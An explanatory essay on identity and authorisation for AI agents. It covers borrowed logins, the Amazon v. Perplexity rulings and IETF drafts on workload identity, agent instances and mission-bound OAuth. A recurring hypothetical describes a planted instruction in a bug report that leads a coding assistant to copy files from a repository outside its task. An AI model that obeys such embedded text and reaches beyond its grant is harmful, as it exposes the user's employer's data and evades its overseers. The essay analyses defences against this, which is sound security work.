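Web browsers also run strangers' code under the user's account, but they are tolerably safe only because they keep that code away from most of what the user can reach. For example, a page from one site can't normally read what another site shows the user. An assistant's context has no equally dependable barrier between the user's instruction and a stranger's text.

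### Why people lend their logins anyway

Fisher and Galluzzo accept that convenience is a real reason to run agents locally, since many developers prefer to work on their own machines. They expect local agents to remain in use, so they recommend confining them, for example in a container that limits what the agent can access.

A better defence is that some services offer no other route. Alcorn gives two examples. In one, an organisation's policy blocks OAuth connections, so the agent has to sign in through a browser, with a password and a second check each time. In the other, an action such as a billing change can only be completed on a web page. In either case, the user has to lend the agent her login or do the task herself. Otsuka and colleagues see a wider pattern, in which companies block any agent without company-issued credentials and employees keep using the agents through channels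 that nobody logs.

Alcorn still doesn't think borrowed logins are a good arrangement, because they are hard to audit action by action and hard to revoke narrowly. He wants something like OAuth's limited grants for agents that work unattended. He also reports that when a browser holds several sign-ins, a "continue with" button can silently pick the wrong one, such as the user's personal account instead of her work account. People usually have several accounts, so "the user's account" may not identify just one.

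Services also check whether the user is present, for example by asking for a one-time code or a tap on her phone. Alcorn counts these checks among his agent's failures because the agent has to wait for its user, but they are working as the service intended. They are meant to distinguish Alice from her software, a difference that doesn't matter under the account answer.

Fisher and Galluzzo admit that consumer cases are harder than company ones. Alice's employer can require assistants to connect through OAuth, but a shop can't set requirements for its customers' assistants, and may not be able to tell an assistant from a customer if the two share a login. FIDO (Fast Identity Online), a standards body for sign-in, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that people will go on sharing logins unless the secure method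 is also easy. Users could still share their passwords even with a proper connection, since MCP lets a program ask the user for more information partway through a task, and an agent could use that feature to request a password. The protocol warns against using it for sensitive information.

### How common it is

There seems to be no good figure for how common these arrangements are. Otsuka and colleagues took their figures of 21.9% for independent principals and 45.6% for shared API keys from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee (2026). Gravitee sells software for managing and securing agents, so it benefits if companies think their arrangements are poor.

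A post by The Nexus Guard on the developer site DEV Community, *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, puts the sample at over 900 executives and practitioners. It credits the same percentages to a different company, AGAT Software. Gravitee's announcement presents the research as its own, so Gravitee is the likelier origin, and the post is a weak source on the details. Still, the post's wording changes the meaning of the 45.6% figure, which it gives as the share of technical teams that use shared API keys when one agent authenticates to another.

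If that reading is right, the two percentages are answers to separate questions and don't divide up a single group. Otsuka and colleagues treat the remaining organisations, which would be 32.5%, as ones whose agents inherit a person's credentials, but that wouldn't follow. A shared key also differs from a borrowed login, because ten agents using the same key are hard to tell apart but don't appear to be Alice, as an agent using her login would.

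So the survey is some evidence that most organisations don't give agents their own identities, but very little evidence about how many let agents work under a staff member's identity. On that, there are only general statements, without counts, from three people well placed to know. Fisher and Galluzzo, who drew on the public comments to NIST, say that giving personal and company credentials to agents has quickly become common. South's remark, mentioned earlier, about how services log agents' requests suggests the same.

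### Amazon and Perplexity

In a dispute over online shopping, courts have begun to consider whether an AI assistant's actions count as its user's. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. By the time Amazon sued in November 2025, the assistant was shopping there in customers' accounts.

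The main ruling so far is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes California. According to the ruling, when a user asks Perplexity's assistant for a product, it takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. The court says the dispute centres on the user-agent string, a short piece of text in which a browser tells a website what kind of software it is. Amazon wanted a string that would reveal when the assistant was active so that Amazon could block it, but Perplexity chose not to use one.

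Perplexity gave almost exactly the account answer. It argued that the assistant is software with no intent apart from the user's, and that using it is like shopping in Apple's Safari browser and letting it fill in the address and card number. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the assistant works out how to shop. Amazon said the law should attribute that work to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct it.

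Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the trial court sided with Amazon on 9 March. The court ordered a temporary ban because Amazon had not authorised the access, and the customers' permission didn't change that. On this view, Amazon can refuse access to an account even when the customer has allowed it.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The federal law against computer hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as a person or a company, and held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They then decided that Perplexity probably hadn't used the tool to enter Amazon's computers, because only the browser on the user's machine communicated with Amazon, and sending instructions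 to the assistant is not the same as gaining entry. In their view, the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The judges added that unclear criminal laws should be read in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation might expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

The ruling supports the account answer, but it is narrow. The judges decided only what "access" means under the hacking law and its Californian equivalent, on the facts of this case. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as for harm the assistant causes, and whether the company could, in another case, control the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. They also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

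The court's reasoning doesn't easily apply to Alice's case. It relied on the requests coming from the user's own machine, while in a typical connected account the provider's servers contact the code host directly. The court's case also didn't involve a planted instruction. Alice did not intend to copy repository C, and a tool can't intend anything, so the hacking law would probably not apply to either of them. The natural target would be the attacker who wrote the bug report.

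Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

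Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says a secure store holds anything the user shares, and that Muse can use a password without seeing it. If so, Muse meets Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model should never see credentials. That protects the password from leaking, but it doesn't help Amazon tell Muse from the customer.

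Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reported Perplexity's stronger claim that its users' credentials stay on their own devices. Amazon's wish to recognise assistants isn't purely about security, since it launched its own AI agent products in 2025. The appeals court thought Amazon's evidence of security risks to its store was thin.

In both disputes Amazon now relies on contract more than on hacking law. It tells Muse's users that the agent's access violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If customers agreed to the conditions, they are presumably the ones who break them, so Amazon's argument now depends partly on treating the agent's actions as the user's.

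At a hearing on 20 November in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed some of the amended complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). None of the rulings so far requires Amazon to admit the assistant.

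## The agent as a running program

Under a connected account, the coding assistant already has its own limits. Kasselman and colleagues go further and say that the program itself is the agent. They define an agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with a language model and a set of tools, services and resources. Workloads existed long before language models. Examples include a payroll program that reads a company's staff database every month and the web server behind an online shop.

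This definition puts the model outside the agent. The program sends requests to the model much as it sends them to the code host, and the company that runs the model also has to authenticate the program and decide whether to serve it. If that company switches to a newer model, the agent stays the same. Alice is outside the agent too. The program can act for her, for another system, or for itself.

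For Alice's employer, the attraction is that companies already know how to name programs, limit what they can reach and shut them down.

In the March 2026 version of the draft, Kasselman and colleagues proposed "a model" for authenticating and authorising agents. By July they were proposing best practices. Yaron Sheffer, who works on another document about workload identity, reviewed a copy dated 1 June and asked for a statement that the AI model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The July text includes this rule. Bu (2026) supported the request in *Re*, a mailing-list message that quotes Sheffer's review in full. Sheffer also wanted a stage at which a retired agent loses its credentials, and guidance on how long its identifier should stay on record, but the July text covers only issuing and renewing credentials.

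The IETF working group that adopted the draft is called WIMSE, for Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments. The register entry for Kasselman and colleagues' text lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, their term for all the functions that give an agent its identity and permissions. Adoption makes the text a starting point that the group can still rewrite. Adoption is also slightly weaker evidence of outside support than it seems, because Kasselman is one of the group's two chairs, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*. The other chair, Justin Richer, announced the call for adoption.

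### One identifier for each agent

Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier, in a format that the WIMSE group is defining. The identifier looks like a web address and is unique within a trust domain, which is a set of systems whose identities one organisation issues and vouches for. In June 2026 the IETF still listed the WIMSE format as a draft. An older format that fits it, from the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), is already in wide use. For Alice's assistant, a SPIFFE identifier might be:

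```
spiffe://provider.example/coding-assistant
```

The part after the two slashes names the trust domain, which belongs to the model provider here because the provider runs the program. The rest is a path that the provider chooses. Another provider might choose longer paths, such as `/coding-assistant/copy-2`, and give each running copy its own identifier. Both choices satisfy the rule "exactly one identifier per agent", so whoever assigns the identifiers has to decide how many agents the company has.

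The identifier must also stay the same for as long as the workload's identity lasts, because access decisions, delegations and log entries refer to it.

### How the program proves who it is

An identifier isn't a secret, and any program could claim to be the coding assistant. The program therefore needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. In outline, it works like this:

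1. The program gets a pair of keys. It keeps the private key to itself and can show the public key to anyone.
2. An issuer in the trust domain checks the program and the machine it runs on.
3. If the checks succeed, the issuer signs a short document that links the identifier to the public key and gives an expiry time.
4. When the program contacts the code host, it presents the document and signs part of the exchange with its private key. The code host verifies both signatures.
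5. Before the document expires, the program goes back to step 2 for a new one.

A thief who finds the document in a log file can't use it without the private key, whereas an API key works for anyone who has a copy. Kasselman and colleagues call permanent API keys an antipattern for agents because they don't identify anybody, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. However, one of the SPIFFE formats they accept is a token that works without the proof in step 4, so a thief could use a stolen one until it expired.

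Step 4 can happen when the connection opens or on each request. The program and the code host can check each other's certificates when they open an encrypted connection, which is simple and strong. But large organisations often put intermediaries between the two. Each intermediary ends one connection and opens another, so the code host receives an intermediary's identity instead of the program's. In that case the program can sign each request, and the signature passes through the intermediaries with the request.

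The checks in step 2 are called posture assessment. They can cover whether anyone has altered the software, where it came from, how it is configured and which machine it runs on. The result can affect the terms of a credential as well as whether the program gets one. For example, an issuer might give a program on an unfamiliar machine a credential that lasts only a few minutes, or a different identifier with fewer permissions. Kasselman and colleagues don't require any particular check, but say that one signal may be enough when the risk is low and that riskier deployments may need several.

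They also want credentials to be short-lived, though they give no figure. Short lifetimes partly replace revocation, since an operator who wants to stop a program can let its credential expire.

The ban on the model holding credentials doesn't stop a planted instruction from using them, and Bu would go further than the July text. He would put the credentials behind a separate component that receives a restricted request from the rest of the agent and can reject it. That component could refuse a call that reads repository C, provided someone had told it that today's work concerns only repository A.

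### Acting for Alice and acting for itself

Workload credentials identify the caller. Kasselman and colleagues use OAuth for permission, with the agent as the client, and describe two main ways to get an access token.

When the program acts for a user, it follows the same approval steps as a connected account, but it identifies itself differently when it exchanges its one-time code for a token. Many programs use a fixed secret for this, which a thief can reuse. The assistant would present its workload credential instead. The token then has the assistant in `client_id` and Alice in `sub`, and the code host must consider both when deciding whether to allow a request.

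A program can also act for itself, with no user involved, as when the company has the assistant check every night whether the code relies on outdated libraries. The assistant authenticates to the authorisation server with the same workload credential and requests its own token through OAuth's client credentials grant. Alternatively, it can present a signed statement that names it as the subject.

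| | Fixing the bug for Alice | The nightly check |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth route | Authorisation code grant | Client credentials grant |
| `client_id` | The assistant | The assistant |
| `sub` | Alice | The assistant |
| Who grants the permissions | Alice, within what she can open herself | The company's administrators |

The workload credential and the access token can both have a `sub` field, and Sheffer asked whether the two should match. If the workload credential names the program in `sub`, then a request during the bug fix arrives with two tokens, one with the assistant in that field and the other with Alice. A service that reads the wrong one would apply the wrong permissions.

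Kasselman and colleagues also distinguish authorisation from a click in the assistant's window. Coding assistants often ask whether they may go ahead, and a user could reasonably think that saying yes grants permission. Under the draft, the program must also obtain a grant from the authorisation server, which might ask Alice to confirm through a notification on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the protocol they suggest for this is a poor fit when the need for approval arises partway through a task. Sheffer adds that this check has to guard against the agent itself going beyond its task, whereas ordinary two-step sign-in guards against an outsider.

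### The morning after the planted instruction

Suppose that the assistant has a workload identity and was acting for Alice when it read the bug report.

The log entry contains both the assistant's identifier and Alice's name. Kasselman and colleagues require each record to include at least these two, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, a number that links related requests, and any risk assessment that affected the decision. The investigator can see that the assistant read files in repository C on Alice's authority. Because the assistant had to prove its identity, the investigator can also rule out an impostor using its name. To find out which of Alice's two sessions made the request, the investigator needs the linking number and the provider's own records.

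As with the connected account, the assistant could copy files from C but not from B. For a job like the nightly check, the program could do only what the administrators had given it permission to do, and Alice's permissions wouldn't matter.

**What stops when someone switches it off?** If the provider stops renewing the program's credential, the assistant stops for every customer once the current credential and any access tokens expire. If the employer tells its code host to refuse the assistant's identifier, the assistant stops for Alice and everyone else at the company. Withdrawing Alice's approval stops only the work done on her authority. A company can speed this up with the Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for one system to notify others of changes such as the end of a user's access. The draft makes subscribing to these notices optional, but a system that receives one must stop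 relying on tokens that are no longer valid.

When Alice starts the work herself, these answers are close to those for a connected account, and the main gain is proof that the caller is the genuine program. Treating the agent as the program makes a bigger difference when no user is present, because the job then has no account to act through unless it borrows a user's.

### Why the authors reuse existing standards

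According to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of an online meeting in June, Kasselman said that fear and uncertainty about AI have created an illusion that everything is new, so people tend to invent AI protocols for problems that other software has already had. He argued that "AI is software", so nobody is starting from scratch. The draft adds that separate teams build their own arrangements without knowing about earlier work, and their products then can't work together.

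Brian Campbell, a co-author, also told the meeting that OAuth looks simple but has many security edge cases, and that guidance on them now exists. A new protocol would probably have edge cases too, and its designers would have to find them. Some of the tools also already exist. During the meeting, Kasselman and his co-author Jeff Lombardo shared links to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake on workload identity federation, in which a program uses its identity in one organisation's systems to get access to another's.

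Several of the authors work for companies that sell identity products built on these standards, including Okta and Ping Identity, so reusing them benefits their employers, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Paul Carleton, who works at Anthropic, told the same meeting that how to authenticate agents comes up in every conversation with large companies about the Model Context Protocol. Those customers want something they can install soon, which favours standards they already have.

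Sheffer supported the draft but said that it read like a shopping list of standards. He asked when a program needs OAuth at all. If one program calls another within the same company, the receiving program can verify the caller's workload identity and decide whether to allow the call, without an authorisation server. Sheffer proposed making this the basic arrangement, with OAuth added only when a request has to convey that the program is acting for somebody. Kasselman replied that organisations often run several authorisation systems side by side and that the draft should allow for this. The July text still doesn't specify when an implementer can leave OAuth out.

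### Tasks that nobody knows in advance

The operators of an ordinary workload know what it will do when they install it. The payroll program reads the staff database and sends payments to the bank, so an administrator can give its identifier those two permissions and treat any other request as a sign of trouble. Nobody can write such a short list for Alice's assistant. Today it fixes a bug in repository A, and tomorrow someone may ask it to update documentation in another repository. A list that covers everything people might ask for includes 10 repositories. The bug fix needs only one, and the planted instruction exploits the access to the other 9.

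A defender can reply that this confuses identity with permission. The identifier shows which program is calling, and OAuth can grant that program different access each time. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that agents request only the minimum access needed for a task. Some older workloads also have open-ended jobs. A build server compiles, tests and runs whatever code a company's programmers have written that day, and it can have a workload identity like any other program.

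I expect most engineers would accept this as a defence of the identifier. The difficulty remains, though, because somebody still has to turn "fix this bug" into "read and write repository A". The paper calls the task a mission and relies on a planning step to work out the permissions it requires, but leaves the method out of scope. That omission matters because, if the model plans after reading the bug report, the planted instruction can influence which permissions the program requests.

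Policy, the set of rules for which agents get which access, is also out of scope, on the grounds that it varies too much between deployments. Sheffer argues that the test should instead be whether organisations need a common way to express or exchange policies in order to work together. He expects they will when agents pass authority across company boundaries. The July text keeps the exclusion.

### Proof of identity is not proof of behaviour

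The draft has the same limit that Otsuka and colleagues described for workload identity. The assistant that copied repository C would pass every check in the issuing process, and stricter checks on the software wouldn't help, because the planted sentence changed only the assistant's context.

The usual reply is that no identity system predicts conduct. Companies issue staff badges even though a badge doesn't show whether an employee is about to steal something. Kasselman and colleagues rely on monitoring to deal with conduct. They say deployments must keep enough records to reconstruct what an agent did and under whose authority, and a system that receives a warning of increased risk should reduce the agent's access or run its checks again.

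This is a fair reply for conduct that looks unusual, but the assistant's request for files in repository C doesn't look unusual, since the approval covers C and the assistant may have good reason to read it on other days. To flag the request, a monitoring system would need to be told that today's task concerns only repository A, and neither the workload's identifier nor its credential contains that information.

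Sheffer suggested attaching fresh evidence about the program's condition to individual messages, whereas under the draft it is checked only when credentials are issued or renewed. That would catch a program tampered with a minute ago. It would help against a planted instruction only if the evidence covered the session's context, for instance by showing that the model had just read text from a stranger. Kasselman and colleagues allow "operational state" as one of the signals, so a provider could try this, but they don't describe how.

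### Agents that may not be workloads

The main objection in the working group was to the definition itself. According to the IETF notes of its July meeting, one participant asked whether the draft could separate "agent" from "workload". Another opposed adopting the draft at that stage because he thought it conflated the two. Arndt Schwenkschuster, who edits the group's document on credentials, was in favour but wanted crisp definitions. Most speakers supported the work.

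A participant named Pam gave the most specific reason for doubt. She didn't believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether something with only a client ID and a secret is one. Suppose Alice's company uses a small outside product that gives the code host only those two things. A program is certainly running somewhere, but the code host has only a registration and a password-like string. It can't tell how many programs use them or whether the provider has ever checked those programs. One possible reply is that such a product is a workload with a bad credential, which the paper advises replacing. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't help a service whose suppliers haven't followed the advice.

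The same problem affects Alice's assistant, because her employer doesn't run it. Sheffer thinks the workload model suits organisations that build, operate and check their own programs. He thinks it suits rented agents much less well, because the customer may be unable to inspect the program, put credentials into it or control when its identity begins and ends. The employer can decide whether to trust the identifier `spiffe://provider.example/coding-assistant`, but the provider does the checks behind it. Sheffer asked the authors to acknowledge this limit, but the July text doesn't discuss it. The text does cover requests that cross from one authorisation server to another, which solves only the token part of the problem.

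Huawei's Ni and Liu had their own draft before the group adopted this one. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also starts from WIMSE, but its stated aim is to establish "independent identities and credential management mechanisms for AI agents", whereas Kasselman and colleagues aim to give agents the identities that other programs already have. The two drafts may differ little in practice. At the July meeting, a participant listed as Peter L., who is probably Liu, said that they were similar and asked how they related.

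### One program with many copies, users and sub-agents

This view is hardest to apply when an assistant runs as thousands of copies. If they all share one identifier, the log doesn't show which copy did what. If each has its own, there are thousands of identifiers to manage, and a permission granted to one copy is useless when the next request goes to another. One possible reply is that the provider may pick whichever level suits it, and that the WIMSE group's architecture document distinguishes a workload from an instance of one. But the July text doesn't say which of the two is the agent.

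The reverse also happens, as with the copy that handles both Alice's bug fix and Bob's session. When both sessions use OAuth, the `sub` field identifies Alice in one token and Bob in the other. But the program holds both tokens and has to pick the right one for each request. If it used Alice's token for Bob, every signature would still be valid, and the code host would have no sign of the mistake.

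Sub-agents raise a similar problem. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that sub-agents act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request seems to come from that agent. Lombardo asked how they could share a credential that requires proof of a private key, and Aaron Parecki, another co-author of the draft, pointed to OAuth mechanisms that could prevent the sharing. Those answers work when a sub-agent runs as a separate program, but Alice's two sub-agents run inside the same copy of the assistant, which legitimately uses its own key for both.

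*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, August 2026) is meant to solve part of the counting problem. It builds on Kasselman and colleagues' framework and is intended for companies that host many agents for each customer. These agents often belong to a chat channel, a repository or an automated series of jobs, and can last for weeks or months. Carleton observes that the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials for it, so nobody does, and all of a customer's agents end up sharing one credential.

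In Carleton's design, an administrator approves the platform once for the whole company. Whenever an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement for it, and the authorisation server accepts a new agent the first time it sees one. An example identifier is `wimse://acme.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e`. The last part is deliberately meaningless, so renaming the agent doesn't change the identifier, and a service can't guess permissions from it. The statement gives the agent's name, groups, roles and chat channel separately, and an administrator decides which of those lead to which permissions.

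Carleton still calls these agents workloads, but he now uses the word for something other than a process on a machine. His agent has its own context and configuration, and it presumably remains the same agent when the platform restarts the software that runs it. If Alice's company had an agent for repository A, Alice and Bob might both give it work, and the log would show that agent's identifier whichever copy of the program was running.

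He describes the draft as early and exploratory, and says that it doesn't represent Anthropic's position. The draft also covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so the nightly check could use it, but the bug fix that Alice asked for could not.

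## The agent as a single session

Kasselman and colleagues count Alice's bug session and her documentation session as one agent, because the same program runs both. That is awkward the morning after the planted instruction, because only the bug session read the attacker's report, and the security team has good reason to stop it and leave the documentation session running. If each session counts as a separate agent, the rules can treat the two differently.

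### Why trust in one session says little about another

A language model carries nothing from one call to the next except what the program sends it. Alice's two sessions share the model's weights, the program's code and her employer's standing instructions, but each has its own context. The bug session's context contains a stranger's bug report, while the documentation session's contains pages that her colleagues wrote. An attack on the bug session can therefore leave the documentation session untouched, along with Bob's session, even though the same copy of the program runs Bob's session and the bug session.

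Treating the agent as a single session also suits permissions, because a rule could limit the session's access to what its task requires and remove that access when the session ends.

The sessions aren't fully independent, though, because they use the same model. If the model followed the planted sentence in one session, it will probably do so in another that reads the same report. Misbehaviour in one session is therefore evidence against the whole program, but good behaviour is only weak evidence that other sessions will behave well, because the session may never have encountered an attack.

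### How a session gets a name

McGuinness's draft on agent instances would give each session a name of its own. Applied to Alice, it works like this:

1. Alice approves the assistant once, through the usual OAuth steps. Her approval covers the program as a whole.
2. When she asks for the bug fix, the provider's control plane (the software that starts, supervises and stops sessions) opens a session with its own pair of keys.
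3. An "agent attester", which is normally the control plane itself, signs a short statement. It contains an identifier for the session, the program's `client_id` and the session's public key, and it can also name the model. In McGuinness's worked example the statement expires after five minutes.
4. The program sends the statement to the authorisation server and proves that it holds the session's private key. The server verifies the signature and checks that it trusts this attester for this program.
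5. The server issues an access token with Alice in `sub`, the assistant in `client_id` and the session in `act`. The token works only with the session's key, and in the example it lasts half an hour.
6. The code host can now log the session by name, slow it down if it sends too many requests, or ask for a person's confirmation before it deletes anything.

Once a program has registered for this arrangement, the authorisation server must refuse any token request from it that lacks a statement, except for renewals and any other exceptions that the registration or the server's policy allows. Otherwise a session could leave out the statement and get an ordinary token that doesn't identify it.

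In McGuinness's design, the attester generates an identifier for the session, keeps it the same for the life of the instance, and must not give it to another instance while an auditor might still need it. McGuinness rejects the simpler option of using the fingerprint of the session's key as its name, because platforms replace keys routinely, for instance when they move a session to another machine. The session would get a new name each time, so its log entries would no longer be linked.

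The rule on refresh tokens would end the open-ended approval behind Alice's connected account. A refresh token would work only for the instance that obtained it, so tomorrow's session would need its own grant or a token exchange.

### What happens when a session starts a sub-agent

A sub-agent that needs its own access token counts as a new instance, with its own keys and its own signed statement. It presents that statement together with the parent session's token, and the authorisation server gives it a new token that records both. For the sub-agent that reads the bug report, the token might look like this, again in simplified form:

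```
{
  "sub":       "alice",
  "client_id": "coding-assistant",
  "aud":       "code-host",
  "scope":     "read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bug-report-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "bug-session" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` entry identifies the sub-agent, and the inner one identifies the session that started it. The scope is narrower than the parent's "read write", as in McGuinness's example. Since each exchange keeps the earlier entries, a compromised session can still be identified when it acts through sub-agents.

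This works only if the provider gives sub-agents their own tokens instead of letting them share the parent's.

### How far an instance is a session

McGuinness defines an agent instance as "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime", but these don't always correspond one to one. A provider that assigned identifiers to running copies would put the same identifier in the tokens for Alice's bug session and Bob's session, and only `sub` would distinguish them. A single task could also take three sessions over a week.

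Most of the draft's details fit the session best. The sample identifiers begin with `sess-`, and an instance keeps its name when it moves to another machine. McGuinness also recommends that platforms limit an instance's lifetime to the task or session it represents. But this is only a recommendation, and the authorisation server cannot check from the messages it receives whether a platform follows it. He warns that an attester that issues one identifier for a pool of instances silently removes the separation between them. Alice's employer would have to rely on the provider to say what each identifier covers.

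The statement has the same trust problem, because the provider normally vouches for its own sessions. McGuinness allows for stronger evidence from the hardware, or for a separate attester such as the employer. If the assistant runs on Alice's laptop, the statement shows only that the provider opened a session for someone signed in to her account and tied that session to a key. Someone who stole her provider login could open sessions in her name.

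The design is also still changing. It depends on McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), an individual draft that he has already replaced with another.

### Approvals that cover too much for too long

McGuinness acknowledges that naming the session, like naming the program, doesn't limit what a planted instruction can do within the existing approval. The bug session could still copy files from repository C unless its permissions are also narrowed to fit the session.

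Ordinary OAuth grants make this difficult. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of the problem without proposing a solution. In one, a user asks a desktop agent to clean up her downloads folder. The agent needs access only to that folder, and only until it finishes. But OAuth wasn't designed to manage permissions on a user's own machine, and developers often install such agents with broad, permanent access.

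In another example, a user asks her assistant to plan a picnic, and the assistant gets access to her calendar, a map service and a park-booking service. If she cancels the picnic, every related permission should end without disrupting the assistant's other work. OAuth's standard revocation method handles one token at a time, so the application would need its own list of which tokens belonged to the picnic.

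Splitting a task among sub-agents makes limits harder to enforce. In Chen and colleagues' travel example, a user allows a total of 100 units for a trip, and the assistant gives the flight to one agent and the hotel to another. Each booking can be within its agent's permission while the two together exceed 100. Similarly, Alice might limit how many files the whole bug fix may read, which neither sub-agent could check alone.

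Some of Chen and colleagues' examples count against treating the session as the unit. A home hub that turns on the lights and the coffee maker every weekday needs permission that lasts for months, and its owner would not want to approve it each morning. For this case, they ask for a condition on the permission, such as the time of day, which ordinary scopes can't express.

### Transaction tokens

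A session can send hundreds of requests, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend a credential that covers only one request. Suppose the assistant asks the code host for a file in repository A. The code host is probably several programs, one of which receives the request while others check permissions and fetch the file. If the receiving program passes the access token to the others, a copy may end up in a log file or crash report, where a thief could find it and use it to request something else.

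The receiving program can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token. The issuer adds a unique transaction identifier, information about who is asking and from where, and the details of the request. The new token is valid only for that request, usually for a short time. Someone who steals it can't change the details, such as a file name, use it for another request, or present it in place of an access token.

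This protects against theft inside the code host but does nothing about the planted instruction. If the assistant asked for a file in repository C, the code host would produce a valid transaction token for that request too. McGuinness sees the two mechanisms as complementary, since a transaction token could carry the session's identifier to the program that fetches the file.

### Missions

Alice's employer needs a limit on the task, which Kasselman and colleagues call the mission. They do not specify how to turn a mission into permissions. McGuinness (2026) tries to fill that gap in another individual draft, *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*.

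In Alice's case, the assistant would send the authorisation server a structured description of the task, including its goal, the resources it concerns and any constraints. The server would work out the permissions needed, here to read and write in repository A, and ask her to approve them. It would then record the mission along with cryptographic fingerprints of the task and the permissions, so that a later change to either could be detected. Every access token for the task would carry those permissions and refer to the mission. Before issuing or renewing a token, the server would check that the mission was still active. If Alice cancelled it, the assistant would get no more tokens, though a token it already held could keep working until it expired.

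With this arrangement the code host would refuse the request for repository C, because the token would cover only A.

However, a mission differs from a session because it can continue through several. Sub-agents can draw on a mission but never widen it. McGuinness recommends a separate mission for each task, so an agent with many tasks holds many missions.

McGuinness deliberately doesn't standardise how the server derives the permissions. In the simplest version, the assistant proposes them after reading the bug report and the server can only narrow the proposal, which leaves Alice's approval as the main check. The draft also doesn't test whether each action serves the task. If the planted sentence had told the assistant to delete the tests in repository A, the token would have allowed it. McGuinness leaves that test to a separate layer that would evaluate actions as they happen.

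### Alice's session and its two sub-agents

If the provider adopts the instance draft and gives each sub-agent its own token, the answers to the investigator's questions depend on whether Alice's approval covers the whole assistant or only the bug fix.

| | Approval for the whole assistant | Approval for the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the log | The sub-agent, the session, the assistant and Alice | The same, plus the mission |
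| What the planted instruction can copy | Files from C | Nothing from B or C |
| What someone can stop separately | One sub-agent, or the session | Also everything done for the task, in any session |

The log is much better than under the earlier answers because the investigator can see that the sub-agent which read the bug report also asked for the files, and can tell it apart from the other sub-agent and from Alice's documentation session. The code host can report the sub-agent's identifier, the provider can end that sub-agent, and the authorisation server can revoke that one instance while Bob's work continues. A code host that checks only a token's signature and expiry time might still accept the sub-agent's last token until it expires.

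Stopping one sub-agent may not be enough, because a sub-agent's result normally goes into the context of the session that started it. If the summary of the bug report repeated the planted sentence, the parent may follow it and may pass it to the other sub-agent. The nested `act` entries show who started whom but not what text was returned, so a cautious investigator would end the parent and both sub-agents.

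### What the session answer costs

Short-lived names make it hard to judge an assistant by its record. If Alice's employer wants to stop trusting the assistant after three incidents, an auditor has to group the log entries by something that lasts, such as the `client_id` in each token. That works as long as the provider keeps the records that connect each identifier to what happened in the session. McGuinness also wants instances to be short-lived for privacy, because a long-lived identifier lets every service build up a history of the work done under it, which is much the same history that auditors want.

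Identities also multiply, which makes the logs longer. Nobody has to register each session by hand, though, and the post on McGuinness's blog argues for keeping running copies out of the client registry for this reason. Limits attached to a session can also be easy to evade. If the code host allows each session 100 requests an hour, someone who opens 50 sessions can send 5,000 an hour. McGuinness recommends that attesters limit how quickly one account can open sessions, which means some limits still have to apply to the account.

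The problem of guessing permissions in advance is harder to solve. Fixing the bug might unexpectedly involve a shared library in another repository. Hingnikar and Aguiar of Okta say in the slides for *From Scopes To Intent* that inferring intent is not a solved problem. They quote McGuinness himself, who would rely first on containment when nobody can know an agent's path in advance, and would treat the mission "more as a governance record than as a safety guarantee".

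Containment means limiting what the program can reach, whatever the model outputs. *The mission shaping problem*, another post on McGuinness's blog, compares agents with the web browsers of the late 1990s, which could open both a company's internal pages and unknown websites, though the risks were very different. For Alice, containment could mean running the bug session on a machine that holds a copy of repository A and has no connection to the other repositories. The session is still a useful boundary there, even though it doesn't identify the agent to the code host.

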